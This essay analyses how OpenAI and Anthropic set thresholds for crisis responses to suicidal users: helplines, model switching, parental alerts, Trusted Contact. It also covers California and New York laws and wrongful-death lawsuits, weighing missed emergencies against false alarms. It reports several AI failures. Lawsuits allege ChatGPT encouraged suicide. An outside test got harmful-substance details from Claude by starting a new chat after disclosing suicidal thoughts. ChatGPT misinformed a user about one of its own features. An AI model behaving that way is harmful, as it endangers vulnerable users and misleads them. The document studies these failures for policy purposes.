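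An assistant can, however, refuse the dangerous part of a request and keep talking, which many of the users surveyed earlier would prefer. The family's proposal makes most sense as a backstop. If a company can't make those refusals reliable over hundreds of messages, ending the conversation may be safer, even though some users will feel abandoned.

### The people missing from these cases

Deaths like these reveal failures that tests with simulated users may miss, but they can't show how often a safeguard works. Suppose a chatbot gives a referral to 1,000 people in danger. Ten of them would die without it, and the referral saves three of those ten. The record would then contain seven deaths, each after a referral that failed. It would leave out the three people who were saved, and they might not know that the referral had saved them.

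The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot, but such cases are also missing from lawsuits, since people don't sue over conversations that went well.

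People deterred by a crisis response are even harder to identify. Suppose someone gets a crisis response they didn't need, stops mentioning suicide to the assistant, and dies by suicide a year later. The chat log would contain recipes and homework, so the family would have no reason to connect the death to that response. A policy that deters disclosure can therefore reduce the deaths linked to chatbots without reducing deaths overall.

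Deaths that follow long conversations about suicide may never be linked to those conversations. Rottenberg's and Raine's conversations were discovered only because someone searched their devices afterwards. The known cases are therefore a minimum count of missed emergencies, and a developer can't use them to estimate how common missed emergencies are relative to false alarms.

### OpenAI's safeguards

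OpenAI's lightest response is to show local helplines in the chat. The company counts this among its standard measures and prefers some false alarms to missed cases, which implies a low threshold for showing helplines.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced another response that works within the conversation. Axios reports that ChatGPT began switching some conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when it detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently. If the reasoning model simply gives better answers, switching has almost no downside for the user, and a very low threshold makes sense.

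That autumn, some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained on social media that ChatGPT replaced it without asking them when they wrote about something emotional. These complaints don't show how many users minded, but they fit the earlier evidence that people notice when the voice they have been confiding in changes, and that a gentle tone may not hide the change. A short notice explaining the switch would make the rule more predictable, but it would also tell users that the software had flagged their message as sensitive.

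Parental alerts followed the same month. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had seen "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, but gave no figures. The alerts work only if parent and teenager link their accounts, and Axios expected teenagers to be hard to persuade. A linked account might have alerted Raine's parents that he was in danger, but teenagers with a lot to hide from their parents may be especially reluctant to link accounts.

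### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched for adults in May 2026, makes the trade-off more explicit than the company's other safeguards do. According to OpenAI, the chosen contact has a week to accept the role. When ChatGPT warns the user of a possible alert, it also suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers checks each case before the contact receives a short notice without a transcript, and OpenAI says the team aims to finish in under an hour.

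Most of these choices make a false alarm less harmful. The user has picked the person, hears about the possible alert first, and keeps the details private. Human review raises the share of alerts that are real. Together, these safeguards justify a lower threshold than an unannounced call to a relative would need.

The design also limits the benefit. An hour is fast enough for a user who is in danger this evening, but not for one who will act within minutes. A contact who receives a vague notice knows to check in but not how worried to be. And because users can remove the contact at any time, someone who agreed to alerts while calm can withdraw that agreement in a crisis.

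OpenAI does not give the size of the team. Fifty reviewers working 40 hours a week could read 60,000 conversations at two minutes each, or one for every 20 of the 1.2 million weekly users in the earlier estimate. A small team can meet a one-hour target only if the software sends it relatively few cases, either because the cut-off is high or because few users have a contact.

The second explanation is plausible. In September 2026, an NPR reporter had a colleague open a new ChatGPT account to see whether the app would mention Trusted Contact, and it did not. When the colleague asked about the feature, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. It described the feature only after the reporter insisted that it existed. Trusted Contact was also unavailable in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers, and said that ChatGPT "may" suggest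 the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts.

If 10% of users in danger have named a contact, the software detects 95% of them, and reviewers confirm 90% of those cases, an alert would go out for 8.6% of the people in danger. Perfect detection and review would raise that figure only to 10%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 17%. OpenAI would get alerts out for more people in danger by showing the feature to every new user than by making any change to the threshold.

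Suicide prevention experts who spoke to NPR gave this some support. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said it would be ideal to offer the feature before anyone is in an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the non-profit Now Matters Now, said its focus groups of people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted this kind of option. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman warned that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, and Rottenberg might have been one of them.

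### Anthropic's banner and protocol

Anthropic relies on lighter responses, namely Claude's own suggestions and the helpline banner. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide and, according to Anthropic's published protocol, when someone asks how to help another person in distress.

This implies a threshold close to zero for present danger. A worried friend may be in no danger but still find the number useful, so showing it to them is hardly a mistake. A novelist who sees the banner in every chapter benefits less and grows more annoyed. The policy is reasonable if users can easily ignore the banner and it doesn't make them feel watched. Anthropic's protocol contains no figures for how often the banner appears or how often users follow it.

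The protocol has no equivalent of Trusted Contact. For concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another person, it mentions internal procedures that draw on methods for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is, but it doesn't specify what the company does when the risk is high. Without such a feature, Anthropic avoids much of the deterrence that alerts could cause, but if a user ignores the banner and Claude's suggestions, nobody else may find out.

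Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside test of Claude's app from early 2026, found that Claude kept pointing testers to outside help within a conversation, even when they pushed back or changed the subject. This consistency often didn't carry over to a new chat. Testers who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts in one conversation could get detailed information about harmful substances in another, even with Claude's memory turned on.

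A lower threshold would not fix this, because the new conversation contains no sign of danger. The app would have to carry the earlier warning forward, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. But someone who was in crisis in March may not want their assistant to treat a chemistry question in June as suspicious.

The table compares the two companies' safeguards.

| Safeguard | Implied threshold | Main cost of a false alarm |
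|---|---|---|
| Helpline in the chat, or Anthropic's banner | Very low | Annoyance, or a feeling of being watched |
| OpenAI's switch to another model | Low | An unexplained change of voice |
| OpenAI's alert to a parent | Higher, with human review | A teenager loses privacy and may stop confiding |
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact alert | Higher, with human review and consent | Embarrassment, or strain with someone the user chose |

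These thresholds are inferences from how the safeguards work. Neither company has published the probabilities or cost ratios behind them.

### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The company must also publish details of the protocol.

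The duty depends on what the user expresses, not on how much danger they are in. The law does not define suicidal ideation, so a company has to decide whether "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up" counts. A cautious lawyer would say it does. The law sets no minimum probability of an emergency, does not require the chatbot to ask a question first, and does not limit false alarms.

It is unclear whether SB 243 covers general-purpose assistants. The law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including giving human-like responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT and Claude arguably fit that description. The law excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but people use these assistants for more than that.

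On the other hand, an analysis for the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. The Future of Privacy Forum also expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue. Anthropic's published protocol closely follows the law's wording, which suggests the company is at least preparing for the possibility that the law applies to Claude.

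New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

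General-purpose assistants have a somewhat better argument for exemption in New York. The law excludes systems used "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to a summary by EACCNY, a business chamber. A company could argue that most people use its assistant for work, even if many also confide in it. The phrase "reasonable efforts" also leaves some room for companies to miss emergencies in good faith, but New York's referral duty doesn't limit false alarms either.

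Other proposals would go much further. California's governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm. He warned that it could amount to a total ban. The GUARD Act, proposed in Congress, includes a ban on AI companions for minors. Neither bill addresses the tradeoff between missed emergencies and false alarms, since a teenager without access to a chatbot can't disclose anything to it. A federal executive order has created uncertainty about state AI laws, although the law firm Nelson Mullins notes that it does not override them as an act of Congress could.

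### A count of referrals

From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and California will publish the data. The count will be hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many people received the referrals, how many followed them or how many emergencies the company missed. Two companies could each report a million referrals even if half of one company's referrals reached people in danger and only 1% of the other's did.

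According to another analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. Companies would have had to submit to regular independent audits, and an auditor could have checked a sample of conversations for both kinds of error.

Detection also has drawbacks that the count leaves out. To find suicidal thoughts, a company may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that this could conflict with privacy law. Even if monitoring never triggers an alarm, it may discourage people from disclosing distress, as worries about confidentiality did among the young Australians.

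### Lawsuits over missed emergencies

Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI comes from lawsuits. A California court is handling many of the cases together, and by December 2026 there were 33 of them, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of actively encouraging suicide. Others also object to what it failed to do, including a parent who claims it did not do enough to prevent their child's death (Washenko, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

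In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The harms they cite include promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage violence and suicide. They also object to the company's collection of children's data. A state could therefore criticise OpenAI both for missing emergencies and for gathering the kind of information that might help it find them.

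Judges still have to settle basic questions about these cases. One is whether ChatGPT counts as a product, since product liability law traditionally applies to products and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. In a case against Character.AI, the court treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what others post, or argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

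The threat of a lawsuit can affect the threshold before any verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one missed emergency in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $10 million. Each miss then costs the company $1,000 on average. If an unneeded referral costs one cent in lost business, and a referral avoids the whole cost of a miss, the company saves money on average by referring whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 0.001%, a thousandth of the 1% threshold used in the earlier examples.

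A referral helps the user only if they contact the service, but having it on record can also help the company in court even if they never do. OpenAI cited more than 100 referrals in its defence against the Raines. Liability therefore gives companies a more reliable incentive to make referrals often than to make them effective.

Human review has a less certain effect. A company that closely reviews a conversation learns things that a plaintiff can later accuse it of ignoring. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's flags as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

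After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, seven families sued OpenAI for failing to report the attacker. The company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). People present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints that September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). A company might respond to such lawsuits by reporting more users to the police, or by reviewing fewer accounts so that it knows less. Courts could discourage companies from reviewing fewer accounts by treating a failure to monitor as negligence too.

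### Whether the law should favour false alarms

There is a good case for penalising a missed emergency much more heavily than a false alarm. A death is permanent, whereas an unwanted helpline number does most people no lasting harm. Companies also earn money when people keep using their chatbots, so without liability they might avoid interrupting users by setting thresholds too high. The threat of liability seems to have had some effect on OpenAI, which announced parental controls and distress alerts soon after the Raine family sued, although it had said that some of the work was already under way.

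But this argument is strongest for referrals, since more intrusive responses need higher thresholds. Deterrence is an even greater problem for the argument, because a needless alert can also lead to a death if it makes someone hide a later crisis, and a plaintiff is unlikely to trace that death back to the alert.

Companies could, in principle, be liable for some false alarms. Someone who lost a job after a needless police visit has suffered a concrete harm, and a company that promised confidentiality before letting staff read a conversation might face a claim for deception. But such claims would cover only the most serious false alarms. No court will award much to a user who felt brushed off by a stock message, even if thousands of others felt the same.

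Reporting rules could correct part of the imbalance without making it harder for bereaved families to sue. California could require companies to have independent clinicians review a random sample of conversations that led to referrals and judge whether each user was in danger. If they judged that 160 of 1,000 users were, the true share would probably be between 14% and 18%, assuming the clinicians judged correctly. A second sample, of conversations without a referral, would help estimate how many emergencies were missed, but it would have to be much larger because emergencies are rare in those conversations. Companies could also ask users anonymously whether a crisis response has made them less willing to mention distress again.
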